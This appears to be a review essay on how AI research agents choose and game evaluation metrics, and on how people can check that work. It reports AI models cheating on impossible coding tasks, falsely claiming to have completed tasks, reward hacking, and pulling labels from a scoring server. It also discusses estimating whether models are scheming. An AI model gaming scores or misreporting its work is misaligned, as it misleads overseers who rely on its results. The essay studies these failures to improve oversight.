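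One agent in the second run began gathering real evidence after a restart cleared its memory of the competition, then went back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place. The human researcher had dismissed that run and missed this work. The project is weak evidence about ordinary research, because telling agents which conclusion to support may have encouraged them to take the task less seriously. But in two of the three projects, the researcher's overall impression of a run missed something important, making it too harsh in one case and too favorable in the other.

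### Errors that reviewers miss

These studies provide evidence for the first two steps from a poor metric to a false safety conclusion. Proxies can fail to capture what researchers care about, and agents exploit those flaws. None of the studies documents the last two steps, in which people combine flawed results and release a dangerous model. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) predict that this could happen even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research.

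Under one plan, each generation of AI agents would help judge whether the next is safe. The final product would be an estimate of the probability that the new model is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden goal. Developers can't safely test for this by giving the model a chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on proxies such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. There is no clear standard for deciding how much weight this evidence deserves, and people may be systematically bad at weighing it. If so, training agents on human approval would teach them the same mistakes.

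Combining the results is a separate source of error. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but share an assumption. Suppose scheming has a 50% probability before anyone reads the papers, and each paper has a 90% chance of a favorable result if the model isn't scheming and a 30% chance if it is. Ten favorable results would lower the probability of scheming to about 1 in 59,000 if they were independent.

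Now suppose the shared assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, a favorable result is 90% likely whether or not the model is scheming. After ten favorable papers, the probability of scheming is about 9%, and a hundred more papers that rely on the same assumption would hardly change it. Even if each paper were correct about its own experiment, someone who treated the papers as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 5,000.

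Human research also contains shared errors, such as the widely repeated claim about precision-recall area, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why agents' errors could be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and they can produce more work than people have time to review carefully, especially if reviewers tend to defer to them. Some future arguments may be too difficult for any person to follow.

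Some of these reasons have better evidence than others. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents produce misleading work, but Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can currently catch many such errors fairly easily. The claim that agents' errors will be harder to detect than human ones is still a prediction. The evidence for shared habits is better. Alizadeh and colleagues, for example, found that repeated runs of the same coding agent made much more similar choices than different human teams did.

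In the April study, people invented the gap-recovered metric and agents only optimized it. One prediction is that if agents also start inventing metrics, a subtle flaw in one would affect every later study that optimizes against it. Arcadia's agents have already replaced a metric on their own, though the new one was better.

### Kinds of research and how people check them

How likely these errors are depends on how people can check the work. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes three kinds of research on this basis. In "number go up" research, people mainly check whether a clear metric improved. In "normal science", they judge whether experiments were sound, whether an interpretation fits the data, and what it predicts, and further experiments can correct their judgments. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy and long-range forecasting, no experiment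 or formal proof can settle the question when someone has to make a decision, so people can only think and argue about it.

The categories describe how people can evaluate a piece of work, not the kind of thinking it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science here because experiments and mathematics could test it.

Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is normal science and expects people can evaluate it about as well as they evaluate physics or biology. Agents could then do much of it, including research on better ways to check conceptual work. Carlsmith is more worried about the conceptual part, which includes combining varied evidence into an overall judgment of a model's safety.

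Choosing a metric can turn a hard question into the task of raising a score, without answering it. It is easy to check whether a method recovers more of the performance gap between two small models. But whether that result tells us how to supervise a system more capable than any person is partly a conceptual question, which we can't answer from the score alone. An agent may be excellent at raising the score and still give a poor answer about supervision.

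Bowkis and colleagues are less optimistic about the experimental work, because even tasks that seem clear contain many small judgments, such as which behaviors to test for and how to present the results. The two sides disagree mainly about whether experiments will expose bad judgments in time. Both agree that mistakes can do more harm in safety research than elsewhere. Researchers can try again after a failed training run, but they may not get a second chance if they wrongly conclude that a powerful model is safe.

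### The case for automating what can be measured

Chen and colleagues respond to this worry by arguing that their tasks are "comparatively safe to automate" because an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible person's judgment, determines whether a fix works. An agent can't pass by writing a persuasive report about a method that fails the benchmark. The results on hidden tests also support the claim that many of the fixes were real.

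But the benchmark shows only whether the score improved. People chose which benchmarks to combine and which to hide, and they added a check for refusals of harmless requests because they knew a model can easily look safer by refusing more. The teams with a single benchmark had an equally objective score, yet their gains mostly failed to carry over. Some of the benchmarks also use a language model to grade answers, so their scores depend on that model's judgment. The argument is therefore strongest for failures where people already know what a fake improvement looks like.

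In the study's most ambitious experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The solution used about 2,400 training examples, and Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times as efficient as its production alignment procedure. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing this audit directly, and the audit covered only ten kinds of failure. Chen and colleagues caution that the result doesn't directly apply to alignment overall, so the difference in the number of examples is little evidence of what it would take to make a model safe in general.

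They also acknowledge that agents can't optimize against failures too new or too rare to have a benchmark. In their experiments on larger open models, each audit consisted of 548 conversations. If a model did something catastrophic in one of every 1,000 such conversations, an audit that size would have a 58% chance of missing it, and an agent could try hundreds of training methods without ever detecting the problem.

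## Attempts to teach or guide the choice

Developers who want AI agents to choose better metrics can give them written rules, fit a metric to people's ratings, test a metric before relying on it, or train the model to plan research better. Researchers have tried all four, but they rarely checked whether the resulting metric ranked candidates as the research question required. Most tests measured agreement with a guide, with human ratings or with rules the researchers had written themselves. The closest to a test of appropriateness is a small experiment on whether metrics from a system called AutoMetrics led to more successful work.

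### Written rules

The simplest method is to put rules for choosing metrics in the prompt. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) does this with ModelAuditor, an agent that checks medical image classifiers before clinics use them. It runs on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its prompt contains a condensed version of Metrics Reloaded, the experts' procedure for biomedical imaging. The agent first asks the user how common each class is, which errors are worse and whether anyone will use the classifier's probabilities. Two copies of the model then each propose a list of metrics and debate the differences until a moderator stops them. For a skin cancer classifier meant for smartphone photos from rural clinics, the agent chose recall and calibration over plain accuracy.

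Kuhn and Buettner checked an agent's metric choices on three imaging tasks against the Metrics Reloaded checklist, and all of them matched. The agent had the checklist's rules in its prompt. The result therefore shows that a model can follow a guide after a short conversation with the user, but not whether the guide's metrics were right for the three tasks or how the model would have chosen without the rules.

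An agent that follows rules will also repeat any mistakes in them. For example, the condensed version recommends average precision whenever classes are highly imbalanced, but McDermott and colleagues advise against it when missing a positive case is worse than a false alarm, as it usually is in cancer screening.

The debate tended to lengthen the list of metrics. When one copy had chosen the Brier score and the other the log score, they agreed to use both. The final list for detecting breast cancer metastases had at least eight metrics and no rule for which one to follow if they disagreed. An agent can also choose a good metric and misread it. When the lighting changed, the skin cancer classifier's recall fell from 0.59 to 0.47, and the agent told the user that the model would miss "every third melanoma", although a recall of 0.47 means missing more than half.

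In *One-Eval*, Shen, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a more general system that turns a request in ordinary language into a ready-to-run evaluation of a language model. The system uses any metric the user or benchmark specifies. Otherwise, a model reads sample questions, a task description, decision rules and a library of available metrics, then recommends metrics from the library. If the model fails to produce a valid list, the software falls back on simple rules or a default set.

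The model has to label each metric as primary, secondary or diagnostic, which could limit the choosing of metrics after the results are known if people stick to the labels. But its instructions also call for as many suitable metrics as possible. One metric in the library scores code by its textual similarity to a reference program when no tests are available. A program that uses ">" where the reference has "≥" would score very well but could be wrong.

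In a test with 100 requests, the system produced a complete plan for 84. This figure counts plans that include a metric recommendation, whether or not the metric was suitable. Of the 85 requests that reached the last stage, 84 passed. A high pass rate is expected at that stage because the system has a built-in default.

One of the paper's examples suggests that the choice of test questions needs checking too. A user asked about general knowledge and "some light reasoning", and the plan included MATH-500, which the system's prompt describes as competition-level math. MATH-500 also appears in that prompt as a sample answer, so the model may have copied it. Users can review the plan before the system runs it.

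*CaLLM* (Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren, 2026) uses a much cruder lookup. The system adapts a language model to a stream of new tasks and needs a metric for each. If nobody has supplied one, a model reads a single prompt from the task, cut to 700 characters, and chooses among four metrics. The rules are mostly based on keywords: "summarize" leads to ROUGE (overlap with a reference summary), "simplify" to SARI (a score for simplified text) and "python" to EDIM (a similarity score for code). Multiple-choice questions and everything else get accuracy, which is also the default if the model's reply contains no valid metric. The system then keeps that metric for the rest of the task.

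This can work on standard benchmarks, where the type of task usually determines the official metric. But the rules don't fit one of the paper's own two benchmarks, in which 11 of the 19 tasks ask for a line of dialogue and the official metric for those tasks is a version of ROUGE. Since the rules don't mention dialogue, a model that followed them literally would choose accuracy, although a good reply rarely matches the reference word for word.

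For the company with two monitors, a prompt such as "Did this session break a rule?" would also lead a model to choose accuracy as the metric, and the company would then pick Monitor A, which misses most violations. A more capable model could easily make the same mistake given the same prompt, because one session doesn't show how rare violations are or how much harm a miss does. ModelAuditor's most useful feature may therefore be that it asks the user for this information.

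### Metrics fitted to human ratings

Open-ended work such as travel plans or product descriptions may have no established metric. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds one from a small number of human ratings. A language model first writes 17 candidate metrics. In most of them, an LLM judge scores an output on one criterion or against a rubric, a list of criteria with instructions for scoring. The system adds 48 existing metrics from the research literature, then uses a search tool and a language model to narrow the pool to 30.

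It then scores the rated examples with all 30 and combines the results by partial least squares, a type of regression that can handle many overlapping metrics and few ratings. If $X$ contains the standardized metric scores and $y$ the human ratings, the method finds the weights

$$w^* = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1} \operatorname{cov}(Xw, y)^2$$

The solution gives each metric a weight proportional to its own correlation with the ratings. If three metrics have correlations of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, their weights are 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33. This makes the result easy to interpret, but if the first two metrics measure almost the same quality, such as "helpful" and "useful", that quality counts twice. The system keeps the five metrics with the largest weights, fits them again and drops any generated metric whose weight is negative. It also writes a report so that people can inspect the result.

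About 80 ratings were enough on the three datasets where Ryan and colleagues varied the number, and more brought little improvement. With fewer ratings, chance correlations become a serious problem. If 30 independent metrics had nothing to do with quality, the best of them would still show a correlation of about 0.23 when there are 80 ratings, and about 0.34 when there are 37. By default, the system ignores the 48 existing metrics when users supply fewer than 80 ratings, because many of them are only weakly related to a new task and could correlate with the ratings by chance.

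Ryan and colleagues compared the methods by Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that a metric ranks in the same order as people did minus the share it ranks in the opposite order. The table includes DnA-Eval, an earlier method that has a language model pick three criteria and their weights without seeing any ratings. The first three language-model methods ran on Qwen3-32B, and the last column shows AutoMetrics on GPT-4o-mini.

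| Task | Best existing metric | LLM judge | DnA-Eval | AutoMetrics | AutoMetrics (GPT-4o-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.04 | **0.32** | **0.32** |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.26 | **0.34** | 0.32 |
| Product descriptions | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.23 | **0.38** | 0.33 |
| Code suggestions | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.15 | **0.16** |
| Travel plans | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.35 | **0.37** | −0.03 |

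With Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics came first on every task, though only narrowly on two. With GPT-4o-mini, it was useless for travel plans, which had only 37 rated examples for training. Even the best result, 0.38, means ordering about 69% of pairs correctly if there are no ties, and 0.15 means about 57%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

The fitted metrics also passed a basic check on three of the tasks. When a language model deliberately made outputs worse, the metrics scored the worse version lower in 81% to 98% of cases. Rephrasing the outputs changed their scores less than it would have changed random scores.

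These results show agreement with people, which is the right standard only if the research question is about people's reactions. The ratings for code suggestions recorded whether programmers accepted the suggestions. Programmers sometimes accept code with a hidden bug, so a metric could predict acceptance perfectly and still be a poor measure of whether the code works.

In the experiment that comes closest to testing appropriateness, AutoMetrics learned to score an airline customer service agent from the results of a program that checked whether the agent had completed each of 25 tasks. Ryan and colleagues used the metrics to improve the agent's instructions, then tested the agent on 25 other tasks. Its success rate rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when they used the program's results directly. With so few tasks, the two methods are effectively tied, but the metrics did improve the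 agent's work by a standard other than human approval. The system had first suggested five metrics, but two got negative weights and had to be removed. Ryan and colleagues think this suggests that metrics fitted to so few tasks can pick up quirks of the data, and they recommend that experts review them.

### Testing a metric before using it

A developer can also test a metric on models whose rough order is already known. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* does this for language models in training. It looks for evaluation setups, including the metric and the way of averaging, that give a useful signal early in training. Two reasonable setups ranked six Norwegian models so differently that 12 of the 15 pairs came out in opposite orders, and the model that ranked first under one setup ranked last under the other.

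They judged each setup by three criteria:

$$\text{monotonicity} = \text{average over models of } \rho(\text{training so far}, \text{score})$$

$$\text{non-randomness} = \frac{\text{best final score} - \text{score of random guessing}}{\text{noise}}$$

$$\text{ranking consistency} = \text{average of } \tau(\text{ranking now}, \text{ranking at the next checkpoint})$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between two rankings, and the noise is how much a model's score varies over its last five checkpoints. A good setup should give higher scores as training continues, score the best model well above guessing, and rank the models consistently. If the best model scores 46% where guessing gets 25%, and the noise is 3 points, non-randomness is (46 − 25) / 3 = 7.

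The researchers applied these criteria to 26 small models on 80 tasks in four languages. The probability a model gives to the correct answer did better than other metrics in 93% of comparisons, while accuracy did better in only 6%. For three larger models, the figures were 63% and 37%. Accuracy becomes a more useful metric once models can answer many of the questions, so a metric that passes for one generation of models may need to be retested for the next.

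A metric can meet all three criteria and still measure the wrong thing, as the researchers acknowledge. Their preferred metric can do this because it doesn't compare the correct answer with the alternatives. Suppose further training raises a model's probability for the correct answer from 1% to 2% and its probability for a wrong one from 2% to 6%. The score doubles, although the model now favors the wrong answer more strongly. The model may only have become better at writing Norwegian. Similarly, accuracy is very consistent, since it would rank Monitor A above Monitor B in nearly every sample of 1,000 sessions, but that consistency doesn't help a company that needs to catch violations.

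Synthetic data can test for this, because the person who creates the data can decide which system is better. Suppose the company considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm. It could make up sessions with 20 violations per 1,000, add a few monitors to the original two, and see which one wins on each metric:

| Monitor | Violations caught | False alarms | Total harm | Accuracy | Recall | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
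|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 300 | **98.5%** | 25% | 62.5% | 0.40 |
| B | 18 | 40 | **80** | 95.8% | 90% | 93.0% | **0.46** |
| C | 20 | 98 | 98 | 90.2% | **100%** | **95.0%** | 0.29 |
| Flags everything | 20 | 980 | 980 | 2.0% | **100%** | 50.0% | 0.04 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 400 | 98.0% | 0% | 50.0% | 0 |

B does the least harm, but it scores highest only on F1. The added monitors matter because recall and balanced accuracy would have passed a test with just A and B. The company should also repeat the test on many random samples, because F1 is less reliable than the table suggests. With the same underlying rates, A would score higher than B on F1 in about a third of samples of 1,000 sessions, since each sample contains only about 20 violations.

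The company has to decide how bad a miss is, because this test doesn't measure that. Once it has decided, it can usually use total harm as its metric and skip the others. Synthetic tests are more useful for metrics whose behavior is hard to work out in advance, such as the gap-recovered ratio or an average over many kinds of misbehavior. They also have an advantage over asking an agent to justify its metric, because a fluent explanation can't change which monitor scores best.

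### Training on research plans and decisions

Developers can also try to train better judgment into the model, but there is no automatic way to tell whether a research plan is good. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model read published papers and extract from each a research goal and ten criteria that a good plan should meet. The model in training saw only the goal and wrote a plan. A frozen copy of the same model, which could see the criteria, graded the plan, and the reward was based mainly on the share of criteria met. A criterion counted as met only if the plan also passed seven general checks on that criterion, such as whether the plan overlooked a flaw.

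Machine learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans and preferred the trained model's for 70% of the goals. They also approved 84% of the criteria. This is good evidence that experts think the training improved the plans, but nobody carried the plans out, and the experts' overall preference doesn't show whether the choice of metric improved.

It may not have, because the criteria can omit the metric. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find a way to improve the instructions language models are given for using software tools. None of the example's ten criteria covers how the researchers would measure whether the instructions had improved. A plan with a badly chosen metric could therefore get full marks unless the grader noticed the problem in its general checks.

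*PaperGym* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) addresses part of this gap by taking each question from a paper's goal and background, and the criteria from its method and experiments. Only 3.7% of the criteria can be inferred from the question, compared with 12% to 34% in earlier datasets, so a model gains less by paraphrasing the question. About 36% of the criteria concern experimental design. Training three small models on PaperGym's criteria raised their average scores across five benchmarks by about five points.

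One of those benchmarks gives the model a method and asks it to design the experiments. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest of the larger models the researchers tested for comparison, at 39.6%. As in AutoResearchEval, a good design could lose points for differing from the original researchers' choice, so this score doesn't mean that Claude designed most experiments badly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model that came second on the benchmark, also wrote the candidate criteria and graded the answers, so the scores depend partly on its judgments.

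A more direct approach is to train a model on single decisions. *Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists 24 kinds of decision that come up in research, such as whether the evidence is sufficient or whether to abandon a direction. Its benchmark covers ten of these, with 200 cases each. Each case describes the state of a project and offers a few options. Choosing a metric isn't one of the 24 kinds. It would presumably be part of deciding whether an experiment is valid, which is on the list but not in the benchmark.

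A very small model (0.6 billion parameters) got 89.4% right after training on such cases. The same model trained without the project description got 27.8%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had the description but no such training, got 36.4%. Random guessing would get about 30%.

Software wrote the cases and set the right answers by fixed rules, and the small model had probably learned those rules. Zeng and colleagues gave 60 cases from an earlier, smaller version of the set to another model that hadn't seen the answers. It agreed with the key on 15 of them (25%), close to the 23% expected by chance. If a capable model agrees with the key about as often as chance would, either the model is very bad at these decisions or the key doesn't capture good judgment. Until experts answer the same cases, a high score mainly shows that a model has learned the rules.

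### When the reward is itself a metric

Training a model to choose good metrics requires scoring its choices, and that score is a metric with the same problems as any other. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that after training with rubrics, a model's answers scored better than the original model's on the rubric but looked worse to judges who compared the answers as a whole. This can happen even when the grader applies every criterion correctly.

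*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a particular medical fact. The trained model met more of these criteria by writing longer answers with more claims, but it did worse on the criteria about what an answer should avoid. Goel and colleagues had also seen plans grow longer in early experiments, so they limited the length of the final plan.

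A rubric for choosing metrics could easily have the same flaw. Suppose one criterion is "names a metric and explains why it suits the data". A plan for evaluating the monitors could meet it by proposing balanced accuracy "because violations are rare and accuracy would be misleading". The explanation is true and sounds expert, but using balanced accuracy would lead to choosing Monitor C, even though Monitor B is better given the company's costs. Training on this criterion would improve the model's explanations without improving its choices.

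Human graders don't necessarily solve this, since a busy expert may accept a convincing reason without working through the numbers. A model that grades its own plans could be worse. If it has learned the popular claim about precision-recall area, it will reward plans that repeat the mistake, unless the rubric contradicts the claim.

Several papers try to detect or reduce such problems. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an LLM judge known biases so they can see when a model in training begins to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same answers as the training judge, and tracks whether their scores diverge during training. It also leaves out some criteria at random at each step to make exploitation harder. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries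 to repair faulty rubrics before training starts.

These methods would help least with a plausible but inappropriate metric. If both judges favor balanced accuracy when it is inappropriate, their scores will rise together and no gap will appear between them. Randomly omitting criteria doesn't help if none of them tests whether the metric picks the right system.

A reward based on synthetic cases would avoid the need to judge explanations. The model would choose a metric for a problem that states how serious each kind of error is. Software would then apply the metric to candidates whose true order is known, and reward the model only if the metric ranked the best candidate first. This would work only for questions where someone can state how serious the errors are. A model could also learn patterns specific to the software that generates the cases, as probably happened with the research decisions,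 so the test afterward should use problems that people wrote independently.

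## Checking the choice from outside

Training won't prevent every poor choice of metric, so agents' choices also need a reviewer, who can be another language model or the person who asked for the work. Procedures such as committing to a metric in advance can limit the damage when no reviewer notices a problem.

### An LLM judge with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues tested how two research systems behave and whether an LLM judge could detect four kinds of flaw in such systems' work: convenient choices of benchmark, data leakage, misuse of metrics and post-hoc selection. The judge was right 51% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, which is close to chance, and 74% of the time when it also saw the trace logs and code.

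The figures for metric misuse alone were similar, at 49.0% from the paper and 73.5% with the logs and code. A paper that reports F1 looks normal even if the instructions specified a different metric or the agent computed two metrics and dropped one, but the log can show either problem.

Even with the logs, the judge wrongly flagged 29% of the sound projects. If half the projects in the test were flawed, an accuracy of 73.5% means that it caught about 76% of the flawed ones. The value of a flag then depends on how common flaws are:

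| Papers with a misused metric | Flagged per 1,000 papers | Flagged papers that are flawed | Unflagged papers that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 525 | 72% | 25% |
| 20% | 384 | 40% | 8% |
| 5% | 314 | 12% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 295 | 3% | 0.3% |

If 50 of 1,000 papers are flawed, the judge misses 12 of them, and a person has to check about eight flagged papers to find each real error. This may still be worthwhile because it cuts the reading by about two thirds, but a journal couldn't reject papers based on the judge's flags alone. If the judge were run twice and its mistakes were independent, acting only on papers flagged both times would cut the false alarm rate to about 8%, but would catch only 58% of the flawed papers. However, two runs of the same model will probably repeat many of the same mistakes.

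These rates may not carry over to ordinary research because the researchers planted some of the flaws by hand, and planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. The experiment also provides little evidence about metrics that were wrong from the start, since a judge that can detect when an agent ignores the requested metric might still miss that the person requested the wrong one.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for AI-generated research. The evidence supports this even if the exact percentages change, because the paper alone gave the judge almost no basis for a decision.

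### How well AI reviewers find errors in methods

Other evidence on AI reviewers is mixed. Luo and colleagues cite SPOT, a 2025 benchmark on which language models struggled to find errors in academic manuscripts reliably. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (Varga, 2026) reports a more favorable result. It gave six models a 2021 paper on recognizing people's gestures from rescue drones, which reported about 99% accuracy on data from six participants. The 2021 paper had apparently split individual video frames at random, 90% for training and 10% for testing, so the program was tested on people it had already seen. All six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified this data leak.

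That is only one paper, and Varga chose it because it was flawed. The models were asked whether the results were free from data leakage and were directed to the evaluation protocol and learning curves. With no sound papers in the test, a model that reported leakage every time would have done just as well. Leakage also tends to leave visible signs, such as near-perfect scores and test results that closely follow the training results, whereas an inappropriate metric can produce ordinary numbers.

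Miao and colleagues compared an AI reviewer with human reviewers on 40 of their agents' analyses. The AI reviewer's overall pass rate was stable when they repeated the review, but the AI agreed with the majority of human reviewers on only 28 of the 40. The published agreement statistics imply that the human majority rejected nine analyses and the AI rejected 11, with four in common. Rejecting 11 at random would have matched two or three of the human majority's rejections on average. The human reviewers often disagreed with each other too, so these differences aren't all errors by the AI.

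A reviewer who sees each analysis on its own can also be right about all of them and still miss how the agent chose them. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, had the model GPT-6-Luna analyze data on minimum wages and fast-food jobs about 3,000 times, each time on a different sample of restaurants. They asked for the "most statistically compelling finding" that the agent could justify. Two stronger models reviewed the analyses and judged 99.5% of them methodologically sound. But the agent had four common ways to measure employment, such as total headcount or full-time equivalents, and it chose each one at least twice as often when that measure gave the most significant result as when it didn't.

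### Experts who follow their agent

A person working alongside an agent can question each choice as it comes up. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert decides what to measure. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomized trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions. Herdagdelen was in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Joren and Tamkin work at Anthropic.

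Each participant advised a fictional farming cooperative that subsidizes a voluntary advisory service for its farms. The cooperative had to decide whether to extend the service to all its members or end it. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the cooperative's board wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. Participants spent about an hour on the analysis with Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, according to KIberblick's German report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

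They had to make five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with the two options for each:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | crop yield per hectare | yield per operating cost |
| Comparison | adjust for differences between farms | compare changes over time |
| Farms covered | all members | enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | by production | every farm equally |
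| Recommendation | extend the service | end it |

Changing either the outcome, which is a choice of metric, or the weighting, which is a choice of aggregation rule, could change the recommendation. Suppose one large farm grows 900 tonnes and nine small farms together grow 100. If the service raises productivity by 1% on the large farm and 6% on each small one, the average gain is 5.5% per farm but 1.5% when weighted by production. The board would extend the service based on the 5.5% figure and end it based on the 1.5% figure.

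For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favor. Participants didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for its option, without falsifying any data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Reversing the coin changed the chance of picking a given option by 72 percentage points, so the coin determined roughly seven in ten of these decisions. Indifference can't fully explain this, because participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed.

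The evidence on the final recommendation is weaker. The agent's preference about the recommendation itself shifted the participants' choice by 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, however, the agent's randomly assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent may therefore have influenced the recommendation mostly through the analysis that led up to it.

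Afterward, participants could usually recall their decisions, and over half felt that the recommendation was mainly their own work. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. An analyst who is asked why they chose a metric may therefore give a good argument without revealing where it came from. 凤凰网 reports that neither research experience nor education reliably reduced the effect.

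Because every option was defensible, following the agent was not a mistake. The trial shows that experts defer to an agent, but not that they would miss an error such as using accuracy to compare the two monitors. Some deference may have been sensible. According to 凤凰网, 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% with it, and the median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes. But experts who trust an agent because it is usually right about code could also trust its choice of metric, where it may be less reliable.

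The researchers suggest that agents present the strongest case for each option or ask for the user's view first. Asking first may not be enough, since many participants changed their minds after taking a side. Turner proposes an easier version: standing instructions that make the agent point out each judgment call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. The user would then at least know there was a choice.

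### Fixing the metric before the results

Preregistration means recording the analysis plan before anyone sees the results. For an AI evaluation, the plan should state the metric, the aggregation rule, how to count failed runs, what result would support the hypothesis and what decision depends on the result. Someone then stores a dated copy where the agent can't edit it, and the final report lists every departure from the plan.

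The plan takes little effort to write. The bigger drawback is that an agent that must follow a fixed plan can't respond to something unexpected in the data. An agent may have a good reason to change its metric. For example, one noticed partway through a simulation that its measure of archival work rewarded speed and ignored quality. An agent can still make such a change under preregistration, but it should report the result on the original metric too.

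The most serious weakness of preregistration is that the registered metric can be wrong. The company with two monitors could register accuracy, follow the plan exactly and choose Monitor A. Registration could also make the mistake harder to correct, because a later switch to recall would look like an attempt to get a different answer. The company should therefore test a metric on synthetic data before registering it.

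A plan also works only if people follow it and it covers the choices that matter. Pörtner's *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* reports on 146 research teams that estimated the same causal effect. Giving them a shared research design made their results agree less, partly because some teams made errors in following it. Agreement improved when the organizers also restricted how teams could clean and prepare the data. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, the AI agent Claude Code mostly stopped citing its planned decision rules when its instructions favored the hypothesis.

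The timing of registration also matters. The researchers in the farming trial registered their plan, but KIberblick notes that 17 of the 50 participants had already started by then. That doesn't mean anyone had looked at their results, but readers have to trust that nobody had. An earlier registration would have avoided this.

### Keeping the evaluation out of the agent's reach

A separate evaluator can stop an agent from tampering with its score. A person or another program writes the scoring code and keeps the correct answers, and the agent submits predictions or a trained model. The evaluator gives limited feedback during development, then computes the final score on cases that weren't used in any earlier choice. The limits on access have to cover every component of the agent. In both systems that Luo and colleagues tested, the component that picked the best experiment could see the test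 scores.

Someone has to build and maintain this setup, and the reserved cases cannot be used for development. In a small study, reserving cases can greatly reduce the chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose a study has enough data to detect a real effect 80% of the time. If the agent explores half of the data and tests its finding on the other half, that chance falls to about 51%, even if the agent picks the right outcome to test.

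Limited feedback can still leak information, as Anthropic found when its agents used a scoring server's replies to work out correct labels. A secure server can also compute the wrong metric. Separating the scoring from the agent also requires someone else to take over part of the evaluation. If the agent designs the metric, a person should at least review and freeze the scoring script before the agent tries to improve its score.

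### Reporting every defensible metric

When several metrics are defensible, the report can give the result under each. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents independently test the same six hypotheses about trading in a large stock fund, and the agents differed substantially in which measures they used. Someone with only one agent's report would not have seen this disagreement and could have been misled.

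The analyst first lists the metrics that could answer the question and gives a reason for each exclusion. The agent then computes all the listed metrics, with their uncertainty, and reports where the conclusion changes. It should also explain what the change depends on. For the monitors, "B is better if a miss is more than about 3.1 times as bad as a false alarm" is more useful than "A wins on accuracy and B wins on recall".

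The four analytical decisions in the farming trial allow 16 combinations, and a real analysis allows many more. Agents make running them affordable. In Miao and colleagues' study, a complete analysis took an agent about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so 100 analyses would cost about $170.

Miao and colleagues use such runs to estimate what they call an m-value, the chance that a reasonable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. A p-value, by comparison, is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect, assuming the analysis was fixed in advance. If people chose analyses at random from the range of reasonable ones, 5% of their results would fall in the most extreme 5%, but in the human immigration study 13.5% of results fell there.

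The weak point is deciding which metrics count as reasonable. An analyst can leave out an unfavorable metric or add several that favor the preferred answer. Using agents to generate the list doesn't remove the problem, because the agents share habits. If 95 of 100 agents compared the monitors by accuracy, a report that correctly used total harm would look like an outlier. A low m-value is a reason to ask why an analysis is unusual, which is sometimes because it is better than the others.

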